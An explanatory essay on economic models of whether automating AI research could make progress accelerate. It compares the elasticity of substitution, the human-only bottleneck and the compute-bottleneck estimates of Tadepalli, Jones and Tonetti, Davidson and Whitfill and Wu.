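Z is the fixed stock of chips that run the AI researchers, and c is a constant. When technology A improves by 1 per cent, AI labour X rises by η per cent and the human-only share falls by μ (mu) per cent. Tadepalli calls the first kind of improvement efficiency and the second capability. With the numbers of chips and people fixed, he proves that self-sustaining acceleration occurs if and only if

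λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

As before, λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. The proof uses the fact that research capacity cannot exceed either the total supply of labour, L + X, or the human ceiling. In the long run, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises the first limit by η per cent and the second by μ/(1−σ) per cent. Capacity grows at the slower of these two rates, and the feedback loop survives only if λ times that rate exceeds β.

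The table below gives an example with λ, β and σ all equal to 0.5, so the conditions become η > 1 and μ > 0.5. Each laboratory starts with half its tasks automated and nine AI researchers per human. The last two columns show the growth rate of technology as a multiple of its starting value.

| | η | μ | After a 100-fold improvement in A | After a 10,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
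| Only the efficiency condition met | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Only the capability condition met | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

After the 10,000-fold improvement, the laboratory that meets only the efficiency condition has nine million AI researcher-equivalents per human. But its research capacity is only 400L, and nearly all the AI labour is redundant, because people still have to do 5 per cent of the tasks (the Baumol effect).

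The laboratory that meets only the capability condition has the opposite problem, a shortage of AI labour. Its AI can do 99.95 per cent of the tasks, and with unlimited AI labour its capacity could reach four million L. But it has only 900 AI researcher-equivalents per human, so its capacity is 901L. Automating another task spreads the same AI labour over more tasks without adding any. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they increase the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support. If a laboratory's AI keeps learning new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, its population of AI researchers stays fixed while the problems they face get harder.

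### What the historical data imply

The level of technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ and β separately. Tadepalli instead estimates two ratios, the efficiency returns λη/β and the capability returns λμ/((1−σ)β), each of which must exceed one. If technology and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the efficiency returns equal the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

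His main evidence on efficiency is the falling cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of better chips, that cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. He averages this figure with three estimates based on the cost of training models and gets a factor of about 2.5. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, in logarithms, is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. For progress to accelerate, each doubling has to make AI at least twice as efficient.

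Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes on half of its attempts, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software and leaves out the rest, which came from larger training runs, because his model holds computing power fixed. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. From data on how working time is divided among tasks of different lengths, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns come to 3.45. Each doubling of research cuts the human-only share by a factor of 2.5 and raises the human ceiling elevenfold.

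Both conditions therefore hold at Tadepalli's central estimates, though the first only barely holds. To see how much this depends on the inputs, he draws 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges he considers plausible.

| Share of combinations | |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
| Neither met | 7% |

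These results can be used to estimate how much the assumption of perfect substitutability matters in his model. If tasks were perfect substitutes, research capacity would always be L + X, the capability condition would disappear, and the efficiency condition would stay the same. The assumption therefore changes the answer only for the 7 per cent of combinations that meet the efficiency condition but not the capability condition, raising the share with self-sustaining acceleration from 49 to 56 per cent. The growth of AI labour is a much larger source of doubt about whether acceleration lasts than the human-only tasks are.

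Uncertainty about the elasticity σ accounts for only 2 per cent of the uncertainty in his result, compared with 45 per cent for the rate of efficiency progress. This is because σ enters only the capability condition, which usually holds by a wide margin. Even with σ at zero, his central estimates of the other inputs give capability returns of about 1.35. The 2 per cent figure concerns only whether both conditions hold in the long run, so σ could still matter for the pace of research in a given year.

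The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and different ranges would give a different share. The data also come from past AI development. For these reasons, he says the figure is not a probability that AI progress will accelerate by itself. His four sources on efficiency imply efficiency returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10 when each is combined with his central figure for staff growth. The 0.10 comes from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs and found that most gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that depend on the scale of training. If future gains also require ever larger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not obtain them.

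The estimated efficiency returns also depend on how research effort is measured. AI companies have increased their experimental compute even faster than their staff. Counting this compute as a research input raises the growth of research effort to about 1.15 in logarithmic terms and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8. The model otherwise omits experimental compute, so a shortage of it could stop the acceleration even when both conditions hold.

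### Is a long task a hard task?

The step from time horizons to automated tasks is the weakest part of the capability estimate. Choosing between two research directions may take an experienced person ten minutes, while labelling thousands of images takes weeks, but the labelling isn't harder for AI. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, which research often lacks. An AI system could therefore have a horizon of several days on these tasks and still be unable to do some short but essential part of a research project.

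There are also few long tasks in the data. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work, based on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If he includes all tasks longer than one hour, the estimate falls to about 30 per cent. At his central estimates, however, the capability condition would still hold if the figure were as low as 23 per cent, provided AI goes on to learn the longer tasks.

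An error about σ would be less damaging. Tadepalli assumes σ is below one. If it is one or higher, human-only tasks cannot hold back research indefinitely in his model, and only the efficiency condition remains. A higher σ cannot make up for AI labour that grows too slowly.

Changes in AI itself could also affect progress in ways the model doesn't capture. In the model, AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out a possible acceleration driven by superhuman judgement, which is prominent in some other forecasts.

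### If some tasks stay human-only for ever

The assumption with the greatest effect is that the human-only share shrinks towards zero. The share might instead stop at 1 per cent, for example because the law requires a person to approve certain experiments. If it does and σ is 0.5, research capacity can never exceed 10,000L, so growth in technology must slow down in the long run, whatever the efficiency returns are.

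The long run may be far off, though. With a fixed automated share, progress accelerates as long as ω exceeds one divided by the efficiency returns. ω is low when AI labour is scarce, because people do most of the research, and also when AI labour is very abundant, because the human-only tasks limit overall progress. Acceleration is possible in between. The next table shows the range of AI labour, in researcher-equivalents per human, over which it occurs when σ is 0.5.

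| Permanent human-only share | Efficiency returns of 1.07 | Efficiency returns of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | Never |
| 10% | Never | 1 to 81 |
| 1% | 14 to about 680 | 1 to about 9,800 |
| 0.1% | 14 to about 70,000 | 1 to about 1 million |

A permanent human-only share of 10 per cent is enough to prevent any acceleration at Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns. At 1 per cent, AI labour can grow almost fiftyfold before the acceleration ends. If σ is zero, the upper limit in both columns of the 1 per cent row is only 99, because the tasks must stay in fixed proportions.

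A temporary acceleration can be large. If the human-only share in the earlier example of a laboratory that meets both conditions falls as before but stops at 1 per cent, the growth rate of technology peaks at 3.2 times its starting value, after a 184-fold improvement in A. It returns to its starting value only after an improvement of about 2,800-fold. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimated 700-fold algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026. Knowing that one task in a hundred will always need a person is therefore little help in predicting whether AI progress will accelerate over the next few years. The size of that remaining share and the amount of AI labour when automation stops matter far more.

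### When AI also pays for more chips

Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed because he is interested in a rapid acceleration that might end before a company could build new data centres. Over longer periods AI can raise output, and companies can spend part of the proceeds on chips and further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop together with the technological loops between fields of research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

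The condition for explosive growth can be expressed using a matrix, or table, that shows how much a 1 per cent increase in each accumulating input, such as software or the stock of chips, raises the rate at which every input increases. Growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of the feedback loops, is above one. Suppose that 1 per cent more software raises the rate of software improvement by 0.6 per cent and the rate at which the stock of chips increases by 0.5 per cent, while 1 per cent more chips raises the rate for chips by 0.6 per cent and the rate for software by 0.5 per cent. Neither effect is strong enough alone, but when both software and chips rise by 1 per cent, each one's rate of increase rises by 1.1 per cent, so growth accelerates.

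In the baseline version of the model, explosive growth requires AI to take over only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector, and 8 per cent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. In another calibration, automating all of software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

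These figures assume a Cobb–Douglas function (σ = 1), in which the human-only tasks never become a tighter bottleneck as AI labour grows. If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 13 per cent of tasks could raise total research output by at most 32 per cent. A one-off gain of that size cannot support an explosion, so 13 per cent is not a credible threshold if tasks are even moderately complementary.

Davidson and colleagues accept this limitation in their column, where they call the weakening of the loop "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks important. In an extension of their model that adds these bottlenecks, growth can still be explosive despite human-only tasks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's capability condition also requires automation to keep pace, but the extension covers more of the economy. The baseline model does not require this continued automation.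 Even with it, output may take many decades to diverge if the loops are only just strong enough.

### Measuring the loop as it is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by asking how strongly each step of the loop responds to the one before it. In their basic model, the strength of the loop from algorithms to AI capabilities and back is the product of the two elasticities. If a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.3 per cent, the loop's strength is 0.6. They add to this the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which may be negative if ideas are quickly getting harder to find. Progress accelerates when the total exceeds one.

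A bottleneck appears in this framework as an elasticity that falls over time. Progress that is accelerating now may therefore not keep accelerating, and Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI helps with only some components of a system. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power. If AI cuts the second process's use to 5 units, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Further improvements to the second process can save at most 5 more units, because the first still uses 50. AI's improvements to the second process thus have a large effect on the total at first, but the effect shrinks toward zero as that process uses less computing power.

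The other cause of a growth spurt is a low limit on what anyone can improve. If a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, no researcher can more than double its speed. Both problems are more likely when AI mostly makes improvements that are easy to check, such as faster inference, and contributes less to the design of new model architectures. The spurt may also be confined to capabilities useful for AI research, with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

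Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's present strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort without more people or chips, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point.

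The available evidence suggests a gain of about 9 per cent per index point. The index rose by 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8. Studies of AI's effect on engineering at the start of that period did not clearly show any gain. Anthropic's staff later reported that a more advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research effort, which has to triple.

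Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain on human tasks would produce a smaller gain for research as a whole. For both reasons, the loop is weaker than the calculation implies. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the effect of each additional point had risen steadily from zero, it would have reached 17 per cent by the end of the period, which is above the threshold.

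The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly improvement for algorithmic progress, but they also list a tenfold figure that covers all stages of AI development. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the required gain would fall to about 7 per cent per point, and 9 per cent would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-writers describe the calibration as "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

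The loop can be too weak today even if Tadepalli's central estimates, which meet both of his conditions, are right. Those conditions apply once AI has taken over nearly all research tasks and supplies nearly all the labour, whereas the 9 per cent comes from a period when people still did much of the work. In his model, progress can slow at first and accelerate later, as the automated share and the supply of AI labour both rise. Whether laboratories get that far depends on whether the tasks that AI cannot yet do will be automated soon or much later.

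## What past automation suggests about bottlenecks

Automation began long before AI, so economists can study how much it has affected growth. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none seems to have changed the long-run rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) attributes this to weak links, the slower tasks that hold back overall output. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, and it inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

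This is good evidence against perfect substitution. If calculation could replace other research work at a fixed rate that wasn't tiny, a 100-million-fold increase would have made everything researchers do by hand irrelevant. It is much weaker evidence for any particular σ, because ideas also get harder to find. In a May 2026 talk with the same title, Jones said the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. So tasks that substitute for each other fairly well could also have produced steady growth, if new ideas became harder to find quickly enough.

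In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI companies' expectations to economists' belief in weak links.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti fit their model of complementary tasks, each done by people or machines, to American data from 1950 to 2023. In the March 2026 version of the paper, they set σ at 0.3. No official statistics record what share of tasks machines performed at each date, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

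In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the person mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Machines accounted for about 35 per cent of income over the period, and 35 per cent of 3.6 is about 1.3 points of growth a year. Everything else, including improvements in people's own productivity, contributed about −0.1 points. The sum matches the actual growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain, which was 1.2 per cent a year.

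They then suppose that machines improved just as fast but took over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth disappears. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that their share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 per cent, and improving the machines further would have added almost nothing to growth (the Baumol effect again). The equivalent in a research laboratory is an AI system that gets better at coding every year but never learns to do anything else.

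The 87 per cent figure is not evidence that tasks are complements, though, because the calculation assumes they are. The loss is 57 per cent with σ at 0.1 and 134 per cent with σ at 0.5, meaning productivity would have fallen. The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage over people could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case.

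The main estimate has also changed between versions. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti found that freezing automation removed essentially all TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. Some of the difference depends on whether automation is credited with only the moment a task switches to a machine, which contributes nothing, or with all the machine's later improvement. The finding that growth depended on machines taking over new tasks is more reliable than the percentage.

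### Cheap computers and free software

The case for a low σ has to come from other evidence. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that puts the average elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3, and two other recent studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. That elasticity is an upper bound on σ, the elasticity between tasks, so 0.3 is a reasonable choice and may still be too high.

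The share of private business income that went to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computers are now used almost everywhere.

Suppose the price of computing halves relative to other inputs. If σ is 0.5, firms use 1.41 times as much computing relative to other inputs, and relative spending on it falls by 29 per cent. If σ is 1, they use twice as much and relative spending stays the same. If σ is 2, they use four times as much and relative spending doubles. When tasks are complements (σ below 1), an input can therefore become much more abundant while its share of income shrinks.

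The falling share alone suggests that σ is below one, but not that it is near 0.3. Suppose computing has become ten times cheaper relative to other inputs since 2000. With σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share of income would have fallen from 4.3 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. The actual fall, to 3.0 per cent, would correspond to a σ of about 0.84. Jones and Tonetti's model can reconcile a σ of 0.3 with this smaller fall, because machines that take over new tasks earn more income even while each old task gets cheaper. The income data alone cannot distinguish a low σ with many new uses from a higher σ with few.

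Jones's best-known illustration applies the same logic to software. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, and he says in the May talk that having infinite software today would make the United States just 2 per cent richer.

The arithmetic depends on σ. If software becomes unlimited and the output of every other task stays the same, the software term drops out of the CES formula, as the automated tasks did in the calculation of the human ceiling. Dividing the new output by the old gives

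new GDP / old GDP = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is software's share of GDP before the change. For a small share, the percentage gain is roughly s multiplied by σ/(1−σ). It equals the share itself only when σ is 0.5. In the talk, Jones presents it as a general consequence of weak links that unlimited output of a task raises GDP by that task's share, but this is true only at that one value. At the 0.3 that he and Tonetti use, unlimited software is worth 0.9 per cent. At 0.9 it would be worth 20 per cent, and at 1 the gain has no limit.

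The formula also assumes that the programmers and data centres that now produce software would sit idle. If they could move freely to other work, the output of everything else would rise by about 2 per cent, whatever σ is. The total gain would then be about 4 per cent with σ at 0.5 and 2 per cent with σ at zero. Perfect complements would therefore also give Jones's figure, if the freed resources were put to use.

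A more serious limitation is that the example covers only tasks that software already performs. An AI system that can write any program would presumably write some that take over work people do now, in which case 2 per cent is too low a share to start from. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited output from half of all human work, a stand-in for cognitive labour that earns a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, this raises GDP by just under a fifth. That is a small gain for unlimited cognitive labour, but it is about twenty times the gain from unlimited software. As in the growth accounting, automating more tasks contributes more than perfecting those already automated.

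### Borrowed values of σ

Forecasters of AI progress have mostly taken σ from the same kind of data. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI could take off uses 0.67. GATE, a model of AI and economic growth from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a central value of 0.61 and a range of 0.17 to 0.83. Tadepalli also uses 0.61, and Korinek and Suh use 0.5.

Jones may since have lowered his own value for σ to 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by someone who had heard him speak, gives that figure. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives a 19 per cent rise in GDP when AI replaces half of all inputs, which also implies a σ of about 0.2. But this is weak confirmation, because a σ of 0.3 gives the same rise if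 AI replaces inputs worth a third of GDP.

The table applies each value to the software example, to cognitive labour, and to the ceiling on research capacity when AI performs 90 per cent of research tasks and people can move to the other 10 per cent. L is the number of human researchers.

| σ | Where it appears | Unlimited software multiplies GDP by | Unlimited cognitive labour multiplies GDP by | Research ceiling at 90% automation |
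|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | Lowest value in GATE | 1.004 | 1.09 | 16L |
| 0.2 | Bayesian Investor, on Jones's model | 1.005 | 1.11 | 18L |
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 27L |
| 0.5 | Korinek and Suh | 1.02 | 1.5 | 100L |
| 0.61 | Central value in GATE; Tadepalli | 1.03 | 1.9 | 370L |
| 0.67 | Davidson, 2023 | 1.04 | 2.3 | 1,100L |
| 0.83 | Highest value in GATE | 1.10 | 7.2 | 760,000L |

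The value of σ matters little for estimating the gain from free software, which never exceeds about 10 per cent. For nearly automated research, the same range of values moves the ceiling by a factor of almost 50,000, so an estimate of σ that is good enough for the software case can be useless here.

Tadepalli notes that these values come from economy-wide data on capital and labour because there is no direct estimate for research tasks. The forecasts that put σ between 0.2 and 0.8 are therefore not independent, and if these data are a poor guide to research, all the forecasts share the error. The capital–labour elasticity is also an upper bound, so a forecaster who uses it as σ will tend to underestimate the bottlenecks, unless research tasks substitute for each other more easily than tasks elsewhere.

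### Two paths for the next decades

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas make machines more productive. Better machines then take over more tasks, which raises output, and a fixed fraction of that output funds the search for more ideas. Automation therefore speeds up the research that leads to further automation.

They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the slow scenario, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen in the private business sector since 1950. In the fast scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines in every industry improve as computers have. The results below are from his May talk. The March paper has almost the same slow path, but in its fast scenario growth reaches only 9.6 per cent in 2040 and income is 2.4 times the old trend.

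| | Past automation continues | Moore's law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at the start | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Growth rate in 2040 | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| Income per person in 2040, relative to the old trend | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |

In the slow scenario, income per person is only 15 per cent above its old trend in 2060. In the fast scenario, it is more than 20 times the trend by about 2050. In the March paper, income in the fast scenario becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Infinite income marks the point at which the model stops describing a possible economy.

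The simulations start in 2020, so the fast path describes what happens twenty years after machines everywhere begin to improve as fast as computers. American growth since 2020 has averaged far less than 4.7 per cent, so the dates in that column should be later by at least the number of years between 2020 and the start of that change.

Jones and Tonetti also compare three assumptions about how automation ends: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow scenario, all three produce almost the same growth for about 75 years.

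The choice of σ matters more. Jones and Tonetti combine the feedback between ideas and automation into a single number, and growth explodes if that number is above one. It is 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. Their approximate formula for this number multiplies the historical automation rate by 1/(1−σ). Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the slow scenario's number to about 1.3. A difference in σ well within the range forecasters use therefore determines whether growth explodes if past automation merely continues.

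### When production changes to suit the cheap input

All of these calculations assume a fixed list of tasks. But when an input is very cheap, people often reorganise their work to use more of it, and they may no longer need an expensive task. If this is common, a low σ for the present way of working overstates how long the bottleneck will last.

Jones and Tonetti treat redesign as a new procedure for an old task. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model, each change raises productivity at the same task. Jones and Tonetti prefer this to adding new tasks to the list because, when tasks are complements, a longer list can lower output by creating another weak link.

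How well this answers the objection depends on how broadly tasks are defined. Suppose a drug company replaces an animal test with a reliable simulation. If the task was to find out whether the compound is toxic, the company has found a new way to do it, and σ need not be high. But if the task was to give the compound to a mouse, the company has substituted one task for another. Both definitions are legitimate, but a forecaster has to use one consistently. Broad tasks may justify a low σ, but they also give AI more ways to perform each task, so the automated share can rise faster. A forecast that combines the low σ of broad tasks with the low automated share of narrow ones therefore counts the same bottleneck twice.

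The historical data show few tasks eliminated by redesign because of how Jones and Tonetti collected them. For the car industry, they asked ChatGPT for tasks that workers or machines carried out both in 1950 and today, which excluded any task that redesign had eliminated.

However, American firms have had decades to reorganise around cheap computing, and the share of income going to computers still fell after 2000. Any estimate based on those decades already includes a lot of redesign, though not redesign that happens faster than before. Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and much of that time presumably went into rebuilding factories and offices. An AI laboratory can reorganise a software project in weeks, so the delay that kept past bottlenecks in place may be much shorter there.

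### How soon the last tasks go

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model's logic but expects faster economic growth, of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, which is more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest case. Earlier machines each did one job, whereas current AI systems transfer what they learn from one task to another. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show this change. The post's author predicts that robots will do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by around 2030. If so, most of the long tail of tasks that are slow to automate would disappear.

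Estimates of the pace of automation differ widely. At 1.7 per cent a year, the rate for private business, the human-only share of tasks takes 41 years to halve. At the computer industry's rate of about 4 per cent, it takes 17 years. For AI research, Tadepalli's estimates imply that the share halves in about 100 days at the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon. Even if it took ten times as long, it would halve in under three years.

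Part of this gap arises because the figures measure different things. Tadepalli's are based on what AI can do in tests, while Jones and Tonetti's are meant to show what machines did in production. Use in production can lag behind test performance by many years. Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. He and Tonetti expect other jobs to need people for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

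Bayesian Investor extends METR's results to physical work, but little evidence supports that extrapolation so far. The argument is much stronger for work that people do entirely on a computer, because an AI system needs no new hardware to take over those tasks. A large part of AI research is computer work, so the historical automation rate is probably too slow for AI research, even if it turns out to be about right for electricians.

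The post also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. This is true only if machines can do every task and nothing else is scarce. The post predicts that energy, among other things, will limit growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources, which AI cannot create. If any of these is hard to replace, the elasticity of substitution between it and other inputs determines how much it limits growth.

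### From the production of goods to research

In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mixture of goods as the rest of the economy and has no separate list of tasks. When machines take over a task in production, they also take it over in research. This keeps the model simple, but it means that research must have the same σ and the same automated share as the economy as a whole.

Some of the complementarity in an economy comes from consumer demand, because people need food and housing however cheap software becomes. A laboratory that wants a more efficient algorithm has no comparable reason to keep its inputs in balance. It can take the cheapest route and drop a line of work that needs too many scarce experiments. This would make σ higher in research than in the economy as a whole.

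But a mistake in one step can ruin a whole research result, whereas an economy with one badly run industry can produce everything else. Still, Benjamin Jones's value of about 0.5 comes from research teams that write papers and patents, and it is higher than the 0.3 that Charles Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. This indirect evidence gives some reason to think that figures from goods production make research look more constrained than it is.

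The bigger problem with applying Jones and Tonetti's model to AI companies is its shared automation process, in which research is never automated ahead of the rest of the economy. AI companies are trying to automate their own research first, well before machines can rewire buildings or run kindergartens. The model's slow path could be roughly right for American incomes even if AI research speeds up many times over, because a better algorithm raises GDP only after firms find uses for it.

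## Whether research labour can replace computing power for experiments

An AI system that could do all of a researcher's thinking would still have to test its ideas. In AI research, that usually means training one model with a proposed change and another without it, then comparing the two. A shortage of chips for these experiments could therefore hold back even a fully automated laboratory. Tadepalli's model omits this constraint.

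Final training runs, which produce released models, use only a small part of a leading laboratory's research computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute 9.6 per cent of that to the final runs of models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for test runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs accounted for 12.3 and 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

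Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI laboratories are short of experimental compute, not researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. AI researchers would also need chips that could otherwise run experiments, so the article concludes that a laboratory should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of its best people. This conclusion is too strong, because an AI researcher that cancels enough hopeless experiments can save more chip time than it uses, even if its own ideas are unremarkable.

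High spending on experiments doesn't prove that they are irreplaceable. A company might spend billions of dollars on them because nothing else can replace them, or because computing power has become cheaper than research labour. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. Economists also write this as σ, but it is different from the elasticity between research tasks.

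### How much depends on the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its human researchers but whose stock of chips is fixed. Research output is

R = ( γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is experimental compute, L is human and AI labour together, and γ is the weight on compute. They put R into the idea production function, with λ for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find, and work out when algorithmic progress becomes explosive.

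| σ between labour and compute | Condition for explosive progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is below one, fixed compute caps research output, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI. At σ = 1 there is no cap, but the more weight compute has, the harder it is for growth to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute has the other two-thirds of the weight, λ must be more than three times β for growth to keep accelerating. Tadepalli's central estimate of the corresponding ratio is 1.07.

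If σ is below one, progress can still accelerate temporarily, and the maximum speed-up may be large. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited labour and today's compute. The maximum speed-up is (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)), where γ is the weight on compute. Davidson gives labour and compute equal weight, and the last column repeats the calculation with two-thirds of the weight on compute.

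| σ | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, compute two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

According to Davidson, economic estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital range from about 0.45 to 0.87, so borrowing one of them does very little to establish how easily research labour can replace computing power.

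Companies also keep buying chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Even if labour could not replace compute at all, research could still grow as fast as the supply of experimental compute. The dispute is about whether it could grow much faster.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate this σ from AI companies themselves. They assume that each company picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. That gives the equation

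ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The more a company increases its compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to labour, the higher σ must be.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The main regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years listed give only 25. They include a separate constant for each company to account for lasting differences between companies.

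Whitfill and Wu had to construct much of the data:

- Staff numbers come from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees.
- Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018. The rest rely on job postings, salary websites and news reports.
- Compute prices are rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.
- Research compute is always one-third of training compute, a ratio based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

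The equation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger, and in that case experiments have to grow along with the models. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = xK/T

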